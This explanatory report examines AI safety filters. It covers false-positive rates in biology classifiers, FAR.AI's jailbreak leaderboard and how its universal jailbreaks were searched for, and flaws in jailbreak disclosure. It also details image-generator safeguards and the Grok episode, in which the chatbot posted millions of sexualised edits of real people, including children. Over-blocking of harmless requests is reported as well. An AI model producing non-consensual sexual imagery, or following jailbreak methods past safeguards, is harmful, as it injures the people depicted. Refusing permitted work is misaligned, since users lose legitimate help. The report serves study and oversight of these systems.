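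Anthropic measured the 0.05 percent by running the final system in the background on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 during December 2025. This flag rate includes every exchange the system would have refused, harmful or not. Cunningham and colleagues do not report how many flagged exchanges were harmful.

Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges, 100 of them harmful. The probe sends about 5.5 percent of all exchanges, or 550,000, to the second stage, and the system flags 5,000. If it catches 95 of the harmful exchanges, the other 4,905 flags are false positives, and only 1.9 percent of flags are correct. Even so, a flag raises the chance that an exchange is harmful from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 53.

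The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common abuse is. If 1,000 of the exchanges were harmful and the filter caught 950 of them with the same total number of flags, 19 percent of flags would be correct. A provider therefore can't determine this share from the flag rate alone and needs people to check a sample.

A flag that is right 2 percent of the time may be good enough to withhold one answer, since an innocent user loses little, but it is far too weak a reason to close an account. Staff would need about 417 hours to review all 5,000 flags at five minutes each. Waiting until a user has triggered several flags would shorten the list, but some innocent users would remain on it, because a vaccine researcher, for example, may trigger the filter every day.

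### Who gets the false positives

An average over all traffic hides how much the filter affects biologists, because most chatbot users never ask about anything close to a biological weapon and so rarely trigger the filter. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) gives a better idea of what biologists encounter. BioTIER is a set of 542 prompts written by specialists with doctorates, and it includes both prompts that a model should refuse to answer for the general public and prompts that it should answer.

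In SecureBio's test on 29 October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 answered only 37.3 percent of the prompts it should have answered. A week later it answered 56.7 percent, while still refusing about 99 percent of the dangerous ones. SecureBio traced the increase to fewer blocks by the system around the model, and Anthropic said soon afterwards that it had been reducing false positives in its classifiers. Many of the permitted prompts are deliberately close to the boundary of what is allowed, so a typical biologist would probably see fewer blocks. Still, the improvement shows that the earlier setting blocked a lot of harmless work while adding almost no safety on this test.

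Filters can also change without any announcement. SecureBio found that the share of dangerous prompts that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused rose from 46 to 74 percent between two runs. In the first run the model itself declined the prompts, while in the second a classifier accounted for nearly all the refusals. Grok 4.7's refusal rate fell from 88.5 percent in early October to about 80 percent a month later. Test results from launch day may therefore not apply to the current product.

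Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that providers increasingly use wide safety margins, blocking harmless questions that are close to dangerous ones. When he asked Claude Fable 5 how sake is fermented, the service treated it as a biology question and switched him to a less capable model. This is gentler than a refusal because he could still get an answer. He does not think wide margins can work for computer security, because malicious code can closely resemble ordinary system software and the companies earn much of their revenue from coding.

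Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) launched a safety ranking on 1 December. The ranking combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless ones that it answers. It gives more weight to refusals because it covers only harms that almost everyone condemns. It does not yet cover non-consensual sexual images, which the firm lists for a future version.

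### FAR.AI's leaderboard

Anthropic's tests compare its own filters with one another. To compare companies, FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four flagship models in the summer of 2026. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of each company's full service, so the results cover refusals, filters and any other safeguards together.

The researchers wrote 360 forbidden requests, 72 for each of five kinds of attack: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and computer. Half were technical questions whose answers have little legitimate use, and half openly stated a harmful aim. They also assembled 1,500 jailbreak attacks from 67 mostly public techniques. Software combined the techniques at random for 1,000 of the attacks, and an experienced tester chose the combinations for the other 500.

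Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers tested the attacks in three rounds. An attack first had to work on at least half of 8 requests in a domain, then on at least half of 24 others, and finally on at least 75 percent of all 72. They called an attack universal if it passed the last round in at least one domain.

| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random attacks | Universal, of 500 expert attacks | Average cost to find one at random |
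|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |

About one in 16 random combinations and more than three-quarters of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives $58 as the cost of an attack that worked in every domain. But the technical report defines this figure as the average cost of finding an attack that is universal in at least one domain, and no attack on Grok 4.5 was universal in biology. For computer attacks alone, the cost was $24.

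The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower limit on the cost of searching for a combination that works. If 0.3 percent of all possible combinations worked, a random sample of 1,000 would include at least one about 95 percent of the time. Finding none therefore suggests that the true share is below about 0.3 percent, and FAR.AI converts this kind of limit into a minimum search cost. The true cost could be far higher, or there may be no working combination for this kind of search to find.

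All the costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for ranking models than for estimating what an attacker would pay. The automated graders missed 23.6 percent of the successful answers that human checkers identified and wrongly passed 2.3 percent of the failures, so the weaker models may be somewhat worse than the table suggests. Timm and colleagues checked that answers were detailed and relevant, but not that they were correct. They also tested only ordinary chat, while many people now use these models as agents that run software.

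The most important limit is that the attacks were fixed in advance. The researchers left out adaptive attacks, in which software learns from each failure and tries again, because these cost much more to run. Such attacks are often the most effective against well-defended models. Gleave estimates that a determined expert could break OpenAI's or Anthropic's safeguards within weeks. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that a universal jailbreak has already gotten GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. A zero in FAR.AI's table means that cheap, widely known attacks failed, which is still a large advantage over a competitor that hundreds of them can break.

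Newer models have since replaced several of the four. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* estimated that a single jailbreak attempt against Google's Gemini 4 Neon had a 5.7 percent chance of succeeding for chemical weapons and 6.2 percent for biological ones. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the estimate for chemical weapons was 1.4 percent. If attempts were independent, at least one of 50 would succeed about 95 percent of the time against Neon's chemical safeguards and about half the time against Astra's. The gap between the companies seems to persist, though Gray Swan's tests differed from the earlier ones.

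### A minimum standard

Timm and colleagues also propose a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. It requires providers to have reasonable, up-to-date protection, so that no known or easily found version of the listed attacks reliably produces usable help with weapons or cyberattacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not meet the standard. Timm and colleagues argue that any large developer can meet it, because others already use the necessary defences and have described them publicly. These defences include independent filters on prompts and answers, probes, and monitoring of the reasoning that a model writes before it answers.

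A model that meets the standard may still be unsafe, since the standard leaves out adaptive attacks and most kinds of misuse. Failing it is more informative, because it means a search using few resources can find a reusable way around the safeguards. Timm and colleagues credit the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences. Anthropic first deployed its classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI introduced layered protections with ChatGPT Agent two months later.

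Money and time may not fully explain this. Both weaker models resisted biological requests much better than chemical, nuclear or explosive ones. Gleave takes this as evidence that their developers could build stronger safeguards but had not applied them everywhere. He also thinks the boundary between harmless and dangerous questions is clearer in biology. If so, a company that copies Anthropic's biology filter for other subjects should expect to block more harmless requests, miss more harmful ones, or both.

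FAR.AI sent the companies an uncensored version of the report before publication so they could correct errors and fix weaknesses. Its account of this process does not mention any replies.

### Reporting and repairing jailbreaks

A filter can improve only if the provider learns what gets past it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a definite route for reporting jailbreaks. Both companies pay for reports of jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but researchers first have to be admitted to the programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even weaknesses the company has already fixed. A researcher who finds an attack that works on several companies' models may not be free to warn the other companies.

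Google has said that jailbreaks do not suit such programmes because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It relies instead on the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and found no way to describe an attack and no promise of a reply. They also dispute Google's reasoning, since some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, takes reports by email. Barton-Cooper wrote to it in October 2025 with evidence that a universal jailbreak had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

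Secrecy makes sense because an abuser could use a published jailbreak before the provider fixes it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept secrecy for a limited period. They want researchers to be free to warn governments and other affected companies immediately, and to describe their findings in general terms once the provider has fixed the problem or a deadline has passed. Anthropic already runs a more open programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5, which requires no non-disclosure agreement but doesn't pay. The company set it up after the US government cut off access to the model over an alleged jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave take this as a sign that outside pressure matters more than the severity of the risk.

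Companies also judge for themselves how serious the reports are, mostly by criteria they keep private. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that one developer had dismissed a serious universal jailbreak as not on its roadmap, while another had treated the same kind of output as a top-priority emergency. A company has an incentive to play down a report that would embarrass it, and a written record of the risk could help someone sue it later.

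Barton-Cooper and Gleave would have an independent clearing house do the grading. It would also receive reports, alert every affected company and publish how long each takes to fix the problem. Both have a stake in this, since Gleave's organisation tests models for developers and Barton-Cooper has had his own reports ignored. But computer security has worked in a similar way since 1988, when the CERT Coordination Center in the United States began passing reports of software flaws to the companies responsible. In July 2026, researchers from six American universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports about AI models to the same centre, though AI companies do not have to respond.

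## How do image generators block sexual and deceptive pictures of real people?

Image and video services check requests and outputs much as chatbots do. But users also upload photographs, so the service has to assess the picture and the instruction together. Many of the rules also depend on whether the person shown consented.

### From the prompt to the finished picture

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes the layered checks in the company's current image generator. A language model screens each request first. A second model, which OpenAI trained to reason about pictures and content policies, checks the text and any uploaded photograph together, because a harmless holiday photo and a harmless-sounding instruction can together produce a forbidden edit. The same model also checks the finished picture.

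Image generators may also check the pictures that users upload. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), which covers an earlier image generator, describes a classifier that sorted uploaded pictures into three groups: no realistic person, a realistic adult, or a realistic child. OpenAI did not allow edits to realistic pictures of children at launch and tuned the classifier to treat doubtful cases as children, so a wrong label could block a permitted edit. On a test set of nearly 4,000 images, the classifier recognised 97 percent of the realistic children, but a fifth of the images it labelled as children showed something else, such as a young-looking adult. It labelled only about 78 percent of the realistic adults correctly.

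OpenAI tried to stop its older DALL·E models from drawing any public figure. With GPT-4o, it allowed such pictures, subject to its rules on sexual, violent and hateful content, and let public figures opt out. Joanne Jang of OpenAI explains in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* that the company did not want to decide who was "important enough" for protection. Google's video model Veo is stricter. According to Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines*, it has a filter against realistic depictions of prominent people, and Google keeps an allowlist of customers' projects for this feature.

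Restrictions on names do little to protect the man's colleague in the earlier example. She isn't on any list of celebrities, and the service has only her face in an uploaded photograph. An opt-out also protects only people who know the tool exists and act before someone misuses it.

The last layer marks the output. OpenAI attaches a record of origin in a standard format called C2PA and adds SynthID, an invisible watermark developed by Google DeepMind. These marks can help a newspaper or a social network tell that a picture is synthetic, but only after someone has made it. They help more against deception than against sexual abuse, because a sexual image can humiliate the person in it even if everyone knows it is fake.

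### Taylor Swift and Microsoft Designer

In January 2024, sexual deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X, where one post drew more than 45 million views before it came down. The news site 404 Media traced the images to a Telegram group whose members used Microsoft Designer, a free image generator, among other tools. Microsoft's code of conduct already prohibited adult and non-consensual intimate content, and repeat offenders could lose access.

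404 Media reported that the prompt filter in Microsoft Designer had missed requests that led to sexual pictures of celebrities. Microsoft replied that it could not reproduce the explicit images, that its explicit-content filters had been running, and that it had found no evidence of anyone bypassing them. It still strengthened its prompt screening. Either the images came from another tool, as Microsoft's account implies, or Designer's output filter judged them acceptable or failed to recognise them. A watermark that survived copying could have shown whether Designer made the pictures, but millions of people would already have seen them.

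### Why consent is the hard part

A swimwear shop might edit a photograph of a model with her consent, and her former partner might make the same edit to humiliate her. The upload, the instruction and the finished picture could be identical. A better classifier would not help, because the two cases differ in consent and purpose, which the image does not show.

The wording of a request can suggest, but not prove, that the person pictured did not consent. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) examined 1,526 conversations on X in which the chatbot Grok complied with a request for intimate imagery. In 1,469 of them (96 percent), users referred to the person in the picture as someone else. Most of these requests were therefore probably non-consensual, but the study could not establish whether any particular one was. Someone may have permission to edit a friend's picture, and a user who writes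 "me" may be lying. A filter that relied on this wording would mostly lead abusers to write in the first person.

A provider can instead require consent from the person depicted. OpenAI tried this with Sora 2, a video model released in September 2025 together with a social app. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), the service blocked videos of real people unless they had opted in through a feature called cameo, which also let them control how others used their likeness. This reverses the usual arrangement by protecting people by default, even if they have never heard of the app.

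The rule also blocked many harmless videos. A user couldn't animate a family photograph until everyone in it had signed up. OpenAI later relaxed this. *Creating with Sora safely* says that users could upload photographs of family and friends after attesting that the people in them had consented. The attestation is only the user's word, but OpenAI combined it with stricter limits on what these videos could show, and the limits were tighter still for children and young-looking people. These limits could prevent a sexual video even if the attestation was false, but they might allow one that was merely embarrassing.

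It is also unclear how opt-in consent should apply to the dead. In October 2025, OpenAI paused Sora videos of Martin Luther King Jr. after his daughter complained (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2*). The launch safeguards had ruled out generating public figures from text, but evidently did not stop users from generating King. AP (2026) reported in March that OpenAI was shutting the app down, after it had raised alarm in Hollywood and elsewhere. Sora's test results therefore describe a discontinued service, but they are among the few published figures that separate sexual content with a real person's likeness from sexual content without one.

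### What OpenAI's tests found

The table gives results for sexual content from three of OpenAI's system cards, the safety documents it publishes with its models. Sunburst and Flare are the two models in ChatGPT Images 2.5. The GPT-4o figures reflect both the chat model's refusals and the filters.

| System and test | Forbidden content that got through | Permitted content wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
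| GPT-4o images, 364 examples from human testers | 2.1% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4o images, 927 machine-written examples | 0.8% | 14.1% |
| Sora 2, without a person's likeness | 4.0% | 3.8% |
| Sora 2, with a person's likeness | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| Images 2.5 Sunburst, adversarial prompts | 0.5% | not published |
| Images 2.5 Flare, adversarial prompts | 1.0% | not published |

These numbers don't form a trend, because OpenAI used different prompts and counted failures differently. For Sora 2, it collected thousands of adversarial prompts across all categories, ran them through a version of the model that does not refuse, and measured how much of the unsafe output the filters caught. For Images 2.5, the rate is a share of all prompts, including those that produced a harmless picture.

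The sample behind the latest figure also appears to be small. The card does not give the number of sexual prompts, but all its percentages are consistent with 193. That would mean one prompt got a forbidden image past Sunburst, two past Flare and four past the previous generator, Images 2.0. With one failure in 193, Sunburst's true rate could plausibly be nearly 3 percent. OpenAI notes that none of the differences in unsafe images shown is statistically significant. If Sunburst's measured rate is accurate and attempts are independent, someone who tries 50 such prompts has about a 23 percent chance of getting at least one forbidden picture.

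None of the published bypass rates for Images 2.5 is specifically about real people. OpenAI puts "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" in a category called "Other", along with religious satire, jailbreak attempts and requests based on images. Sunburst showed a forbidden picture for 1.64 percent of prompts in this category, about three times its rate for sexual prompts. The card doesn't show how many of those failures involved a real person.

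### How much each layer adds

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) has the most detailed results on how the layers work together. OpenAI ran 3,112 prompts designed to produce forbidden images of all kinds and measured the filters separately from the generator. An automated grader judged that 685 of the resulting pictures broke the rules. The image check caught 598 of them and the prompt check caught 529. Together they caught 658 and missed 27.

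If the two checks had failed independently, both would have missed about 20 of the same pictures. They actually both missed 27, which suggests that a picture missed by one check was somewhat more likely to be missed by the other, though the prompt check caught 60 pictures that the image check missed. The 27 misses are 3.9 percent of the forbidden pictures but only 0.9 percent of all the pictures, which is how OpenAI arrives at a 99.1 percent rate of safe output.

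When the generator reasons before it draws, the filters catch a smaller share of forbidden pictures, but the share of all output that gets past them wrongly is about the same. OpenAI had trained this "thinking" version to turn forbidden requests into harmless pictures, and only 6.7 percent of its output broke the rules, compared with 22 percent for the ordinary version. The filters missed 12.5 percent of the thinking version's forbidden pictures, but these made up only about 0.8 percent of its total output, roughly the same as for the ordinary version. A company could raise its filter's catch rate by releasing a generator that produces more obvious violations, so the catch rate alone is a poor way to compare services.

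The GPT-4o card shows that an extra layer of protection can also block more permitted content. On prompts from human testers covering all the risk areas, the filters alone let through 4.5 percent of forbidden content and blocked 5.9 percent of permitted content. Adding the chat model's refusals reduced the forbidden content let through to 2.9 percent but raised the permitted content blocked to 14.4 percent. On prompts meant to resemble ordinary use, both layers together blocked only 0.7 percent of permitted requests but let through 6.8 percent of forbidden content. That test used only text prompts, so it provides little evidence about the editing of uploaded photographs, which is how an abuser would usually target a private person.

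### What Google publishes

Google's documents describe its safeguards but give no comparable results. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) covers the generator that Google markets as Nano Banana Pro. It lists forbidden content, including sexually explicit material, and says that specialist teams tried to break the model's safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (February 2026) and *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (June 2026) follow the same pattern. All three compare picture quality with competitors' models and include margins of error, but none gives a block rate, a false positive rate or the size of a safety test set.

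For video, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) mentions production filters and SynthID, but again gives no rates. It describes one firm control. Google is withholding the model's ability to change what a person in a video appears to say while it works out how to offer it safely. Withholding the feature means there is no filter threshold to tune, but it also prevents film-makers from using the feature to correct an actor's line.

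### What outside testers found

Independent tests of these services are mostly small, and the testers choose prompts that they think might get past the safeguards. Such tests can show that a safeguard fails, but not how often it fails in normal use.

*Safety Evaluation of Google's Gemini Nano Banana Image Model* (2025) is one of the few audits with a count. It made 24 attempts across eight cases and got 21 images. Two human reviewers classed 19 of these as unsafe, of which 12 were suggestive and seven were explicit. The bypass rate was therefore 79 percent of attempts if suggestive pictures count as failures and 29 percent if only explicit ones do. Several attempts belonged to the same case, so there were fewer than 24 independent trials. Neither figure can be used with OpenAI's 0.5 percent to compare the two companies, but both show that Google's filters failed repeatedly when testers deliberately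 tried to bypass them.

Outsiders have also bypassed OpenAI's filters. On 1 January 2026, the security company Mindgard found that it could get sexualised images of real people from an OpenAI model. Mindgard told OpenAI on 28 January and published on 19 February, according to its disclosure, *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026), which gives no success rate. Researchers still obtained graphic violence and sexualised pictures from ChatGPT after OpenAI had added safeguards in response to the January disclosures, according to CybersecAsia's *Generative AI chatbot found to autonomously generate violent images from benign prompts*, which summarises a BBC report.

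Deceptive pictures seem to take less effort. *Google's Nano Banana Pro generates excellent conspiracy fuel* reports that testers at The Verge met no resistance when they asked the tool's free version for misleading images. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, got the same tool to make a fake CNN broadcast announcing that vaccines cause autism. NewsGuard also found that the tool would depict public figures, although The Verge understood Google's rules to forbid pictures of people such as the president.

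Companies may be better at controlling false words than false pictures. A study by the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, found that leading chatbots rejected false claims about elections while the same companies' image generators produced fake evidence for them, according to AInauten's *Chatbots argue against election conspiracy theories, then willingly illustrate them*. A filter can detect nudity from the picture alone, but a fake news broadcast can look exactly like a real one, so the filter has to identify the claim and determine that it is false. In OpenAI's own tests, its Images 2.5 system blocked 89 percent of the adversarial sexual prompts but only 9 percent of the political ones, because it answered most of the political prompts with pictures that the grader rated safe. The reliability of that result depends on the grader's standard for what counts as deceptive.

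### Permitted pictures that the filters block

Complaints about false positives are common, but it is hard to estimate a rate from them. In a post on Google's developer forum under a heading that begins *Nano Banana Pro*, one user wrote that the filters had started to block entire categories of clothing and made the tool useless for professional fashion work. One complaint can't establish how many businesses are affected, but it does show that blocking revealing clothes altogether because consent is uncertain can hinder legitimate fashion work.

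*The Violation State* (2026) measured a different kind of false positive in a chatbot that also makes images. The study made a request that raised copyright problems, then asked for four harmless pictures in the same chat. Across 30 such chats, the service refused 116 of the 120 harmless requests, including every request for a picture of a coffee cup. In ten fresh chats, it refused none of the 40 requests for the same pictures. It still wrote computer code in both kinds of chat. A company that tested these four prompts only in new chats would have recorded no false positives.

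## What happened when Grok's image editor was opened to X users?

In late December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI added a feature to X, its social network, that let users easily edit other people's photographs with its chatbot Grok. Within two weeks, Grok had publicly posted millions of sexualised pictures. X then restricted the feature twice in a week. Each restriction was a natural experiment, because researchers and journalists could compare Grok's output before and after a known date.

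### The rules on paper

X and xAI already had written rules. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from a European non-profit, notes that X's content rules applied to all pictures, however people had made them. xAI's terms made users responsible for what Grok produced. xAI had also signed the safety chapter of the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, and so promised to identify risks such as child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent.

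But xAI also sold sexual content. In August 2025, it introduced a "Spicy" mode that allowed adult material, including full nudity, on the separate Grok website. Because xAI allowed nudity but not the undressing of real people, it could not simply block all nudity, and its controls had to distinguish real people from invented ones. NBC News' *Musk's Grok AI chatbot is still making sexual deepfakes* reports that when The Verge tried Spicy mode, it produced topless videos of Taylor Swift that the user had not asked for.

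### The flood

A person who wanted a fake intimate picture used to need a special tool, a photograph of the victim and somewhere to post the result. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* points out that Grok's public account on X combined all three. A user could reply to someone's photograph with a request, and Grok would post the edited picture in the same thread, where the victim's followers might see it.

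*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), AI Forensics' first report on the case, examined 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. About 95 percent were replies, and in 97.5 percent of those, the user who mentioned Grok had not written the original post. The posts include factual questions as well as image requests, so these figures only suggest that most edits involved someone else's photograph.

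Use of the editor jumped on 29 December, shortly after Musk announced that X users could edit any posted image with one click, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026). Interest rose sharply after Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times analysis, counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok's account in the nine days from 31 December, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. For comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

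Grok's account soon posted that "we" had found lapses in safeguards and were urgently fixing them, as Fatimah (2026) reported in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*. A chatbot's post isn't necessarily a company statement. heise online's *X fails to intervene* found that users could still make such images a day later. On 3 January, Musk warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. An X spokesperson told TechSpot (2026) that the company removed illegal content, permanently suspended accounts and worked with law enforcement. For the first week or so, the companies mostly relied on punishing users afterwards and left the generator largely unchanged.

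X was also slow to remove images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, all of which Grok had made by 8 January. On 15 January, 29 percent of them were still accessible on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, and the image files stayed online even after X had removed the posts. A 2024 audit by Qiwei and colleagues, cited in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, had already found that within three weeks X removed none of the images reported as non-consensual nudity, but it quickly removed those reported for copyright infringement.

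### How many pictures were sexualised?

Three groups measured Grok's public output during the flood, and each counted something different.

| Source | Images examined | What counted | Share | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 20,000 from 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis | 53% | Not estimated |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 of 4.6 million from 29 December to 8 January | Realistic pictures of people in sexual positions or situations, or in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing | 65% | 3.0 million |
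| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 from 1 to 7 January | Sexualised pictures of women | At least 41% | At least 1.8 million of 4.4 million |

All three used AI models to sort the images and had people check at least some of the results. The shares are closer than they look. In Bouchaud's sample, 81 percent of the people in minimal attire appeared to be women, so women in minimal attire made up about 43 percent of all the images, close to the Times's 41 percent. The Center for Countering Digital Hate got a higher figure partly because it included men and children and also counted sexual poses. Genevieve Oh, an independent analyst, put the share at 85 percent, but TechSpot gives no definition for it.

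Sampling error matters much less than the definition. With 20,000 randomly chosen images, the margin of error around 65 percent is less than one percentage point. Sampling error matters more for the images of children, because the estimate of 23,338 is based on only 101 pictures. The usual margin of error gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000.

None of the three groups measured consent. The Center for Countering Digital Hate did not collect the prompts or the original photographs, so its count of 3 million includes any pictures of invented people, pictures that people requested of themselves, and edits of photographs that were already sexualised. Calling all 3 million non-consensual deepfakes is therefore wrong. The counts also leave out abuse that is not sexual by any of the groups' definitions. AI Forensics gives the example of an edit that removes a Muslim woman's hijab, which could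 be a serious violation.

The figures on children measure different things. Bouchaud reported that 2 percent of images showed someone who looked 18 or younger, but most of these people were not in minimal attire. A manual check found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire, or 0.15 percent of the sample. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's 0.5 percent covers only sexualised images of people whom reviewers confirmed were clearly under 18. Musk wrote on 14 January that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok. Even if that was true, it would not contradict the Center's count, because a picture of a child in a bikini meets its definition.

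### What the paywall changed

On 8–9 January, Grok's public account began replying to image requests by saying that only paying subscribers could have a picture, with a link to subscribe. A paywall can reduce abuse by limiting who can make requests, and perhaps by deterring people who don't want an abusive request tied to their payment details, but it doesn't check what a picture shows or who is in it.

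Before the change, verified users, whose status generally comes with a paid subscription, made 22 percent of the images. Afterwards they made virtually all of them, according to AI Forensics. If verified users had kept making images at the same rate and nobody else had subscribed, Grok's output would have fallen from about 490,000 images a day to about 108,000. That would still have been three times the daily number before the surge. About 70,000 of those 108,000 images would have been sexualised, based on the Center for Countering Digital Hate's figure of 65 percent.

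No source gives the number, and the paywall's effect is hard to isolate. On 9 January, NBC News reported that the public account also seemed to have stopped making sexualised deepfakes, so X may have changed a filter at about the same time. But Futurism (2026) reported that subscribers could still use Grok to undress people.

The paywall was also incomplete because it applied only to requests addressed to Grok's public account, as The Verge discovered and Kotaku reported. Anyone could still edit images for free through a button on X or on Grok's website and app. Critics quoted in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026) called the restriction "insulting" and "not effective". AI Forensics objected that X had made money from the restriction instead of removing the capability.

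Later data suggest that requiring payment did not deter the most persistent abusers. In a sample of Grok's public conversations, *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* found 1,526, dated from 19 February to 27 March, in which Grok complied with requests for intimate imagery. During that period, only subscribers could ask the Grok account for images. The requests came from 839 users, nine of whom accounted for about a fifth of the cases, or roughly 34 each. Closing those nine accounts could therefore have prevented many of the cases, unless their owners had subscribed again under other names.

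The paywall also kept out some of the people who look for abuse. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that searches for child sexual abuse material online, told NBC News that its analysts could not search Grok behind the paywall. The foundation therefore did not know what subscribers were making.

### The block on undressing real people

On 14 January, X announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures to show real people in revealing clothing. DW reported that the block applied to all users, including subscribers, and that X added some restrictions by location. According to TechSpot (2026), X also kept the paywall on image requests to the account.

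The block's effect is easier to judge than the paywall's because AI Forensics measured the same thing before and after the block. People in minimal attire appeared in about half of the sampled images at the end of December, but in less than 10 percent by 13–14 January. A paywall would reduce the number of images but not necessarily the share that were revealing, unless subscribers asked for different things. The lower share therefore suggests that a content filter was working. The filter seems to have started before X announced it, since The Verge's report, *X grok ai policy update deepfake bikini poses* (2026), says that The Telegraph had noticed the same changes a day earlier.

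X achieved this by blocking revealing edits of real people, whether or not the person had consented. None of the researchers or reporters measured how many harmless requests the new filter blocked. Conger and colleagues found that the account now ignored most requests for the kind of edit that had made it notorious, but the filter still let some milder edits through.

### The app and the website

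The restriction X announced applied to "the Grok account", which replies to people in public. Grok's app and website had no such restriction when Conger and colleagues published their analysis on 22 January, and people could still make sexual content there in private. On the day of the announcement, reporters at The Verge used a free account on the app to make revealing images of a person. In another test, a male Verge reporter uploaded photographs of himself, and Grok undressed him on the app, X's chatbot page and the website. The website did not require an account, according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*.

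On 19 January, AI Forensics looked at 2,000 user conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority contained nudity or sexual activity. Its brief doesn't explain how it chose the conversations, so the finding can't be generalised to all private use. The next day, Grok refused a request from Euronews Next for a sexual image, Desmarais reported in *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images*. xAI's lawyers later told a Dutch court that the company had had stringent safeguards in place since 20 January, according to Tech Policy Press (2026), though one refusal that day is little evidence of this. The lawyers said the measures covered Grok within X and on its website, but it was less clear whether they covered the standalone app, PPC Land (2026) reported.

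An edit made in private reaches fewer people than one posted in a public reply, at least at first, but the person in the picture may never learn about it. Outsiders also can't sample private conversations as they can public posts, so the fall in sexualised images on X doesn't show how much abuse stopped and how much moved elsewhere.

### The Reuters test

Most of these checks show only that Grok could still make a forbidden picture. Reuters reporters came closer to measuring a bypass rate. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don't consent* describes how nine of them, six men and three women, uploaded photographs of themselves and each other fully clothed. They asked for sexually provocative or humiliating edits, but not full nudity or explicit sex acts, and told Grok that the people pictured were friends, colleagues or strangers who had not consented.

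Between 14 and 16 January, Grok produced sexualised images in 45 of 55 attempts, or 82 percent. In 31 of the 45 cases, the reporters had warned that the person was particularly vulnerable. In 17, they had said they would use the picture to degrade the person. These figures do not show whether the warnings had any effect, because The Independent does not say how many of the failed attempts included one.

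The reporters tried again on 27 and 28 January, and Grok complied in 29 of 43 attempts, or 67 percent. Reuters could not determine whether the lower rate was due to a change by the company or to chance. Chance alone would produce a gap this large more than one time in ten. With only 43 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be from about 52 to 80 percent, but even at the low end, plain requests succeeded more than half the time. The whole second round came after 20 January, the date xAI gave for its stringent safeguards. The Independent doesn't specify which version of Grok the reporters used, so it may have been the app.

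Across the two rounds, Grok clearly refused only seven of the 98 requests, replying that they were inappropriate. In another 17 failed attempts, it did not respond, returned a generic error or drew a different person. Some of those 17 failures may have been technical faults rather than deliberate refusals.

The Reuters reporters sent the same or nearly the same requests to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined every time. Other testers, who were looking for ways past the safeguards, have got sexualised pictures out of OpenAI's and Google's systems. The reporters, by contrast, stated in writing that the person had not consented, so even a filter that read only the text could have blocked many of their requests.

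### Later tests, from February to June

*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, a paper from Delft University of Technology, reports the largest later measurement. It covers about 50,000 public conversations from the five weeks after 19 February in which Grok had made an image. A vision-language model flagged 2,643 as containing intimate imagery that the user had explicitly requested, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526 of these, or 3.05 percent of all the conversations. Without the few first-person requests, the share was 2.94 percent.

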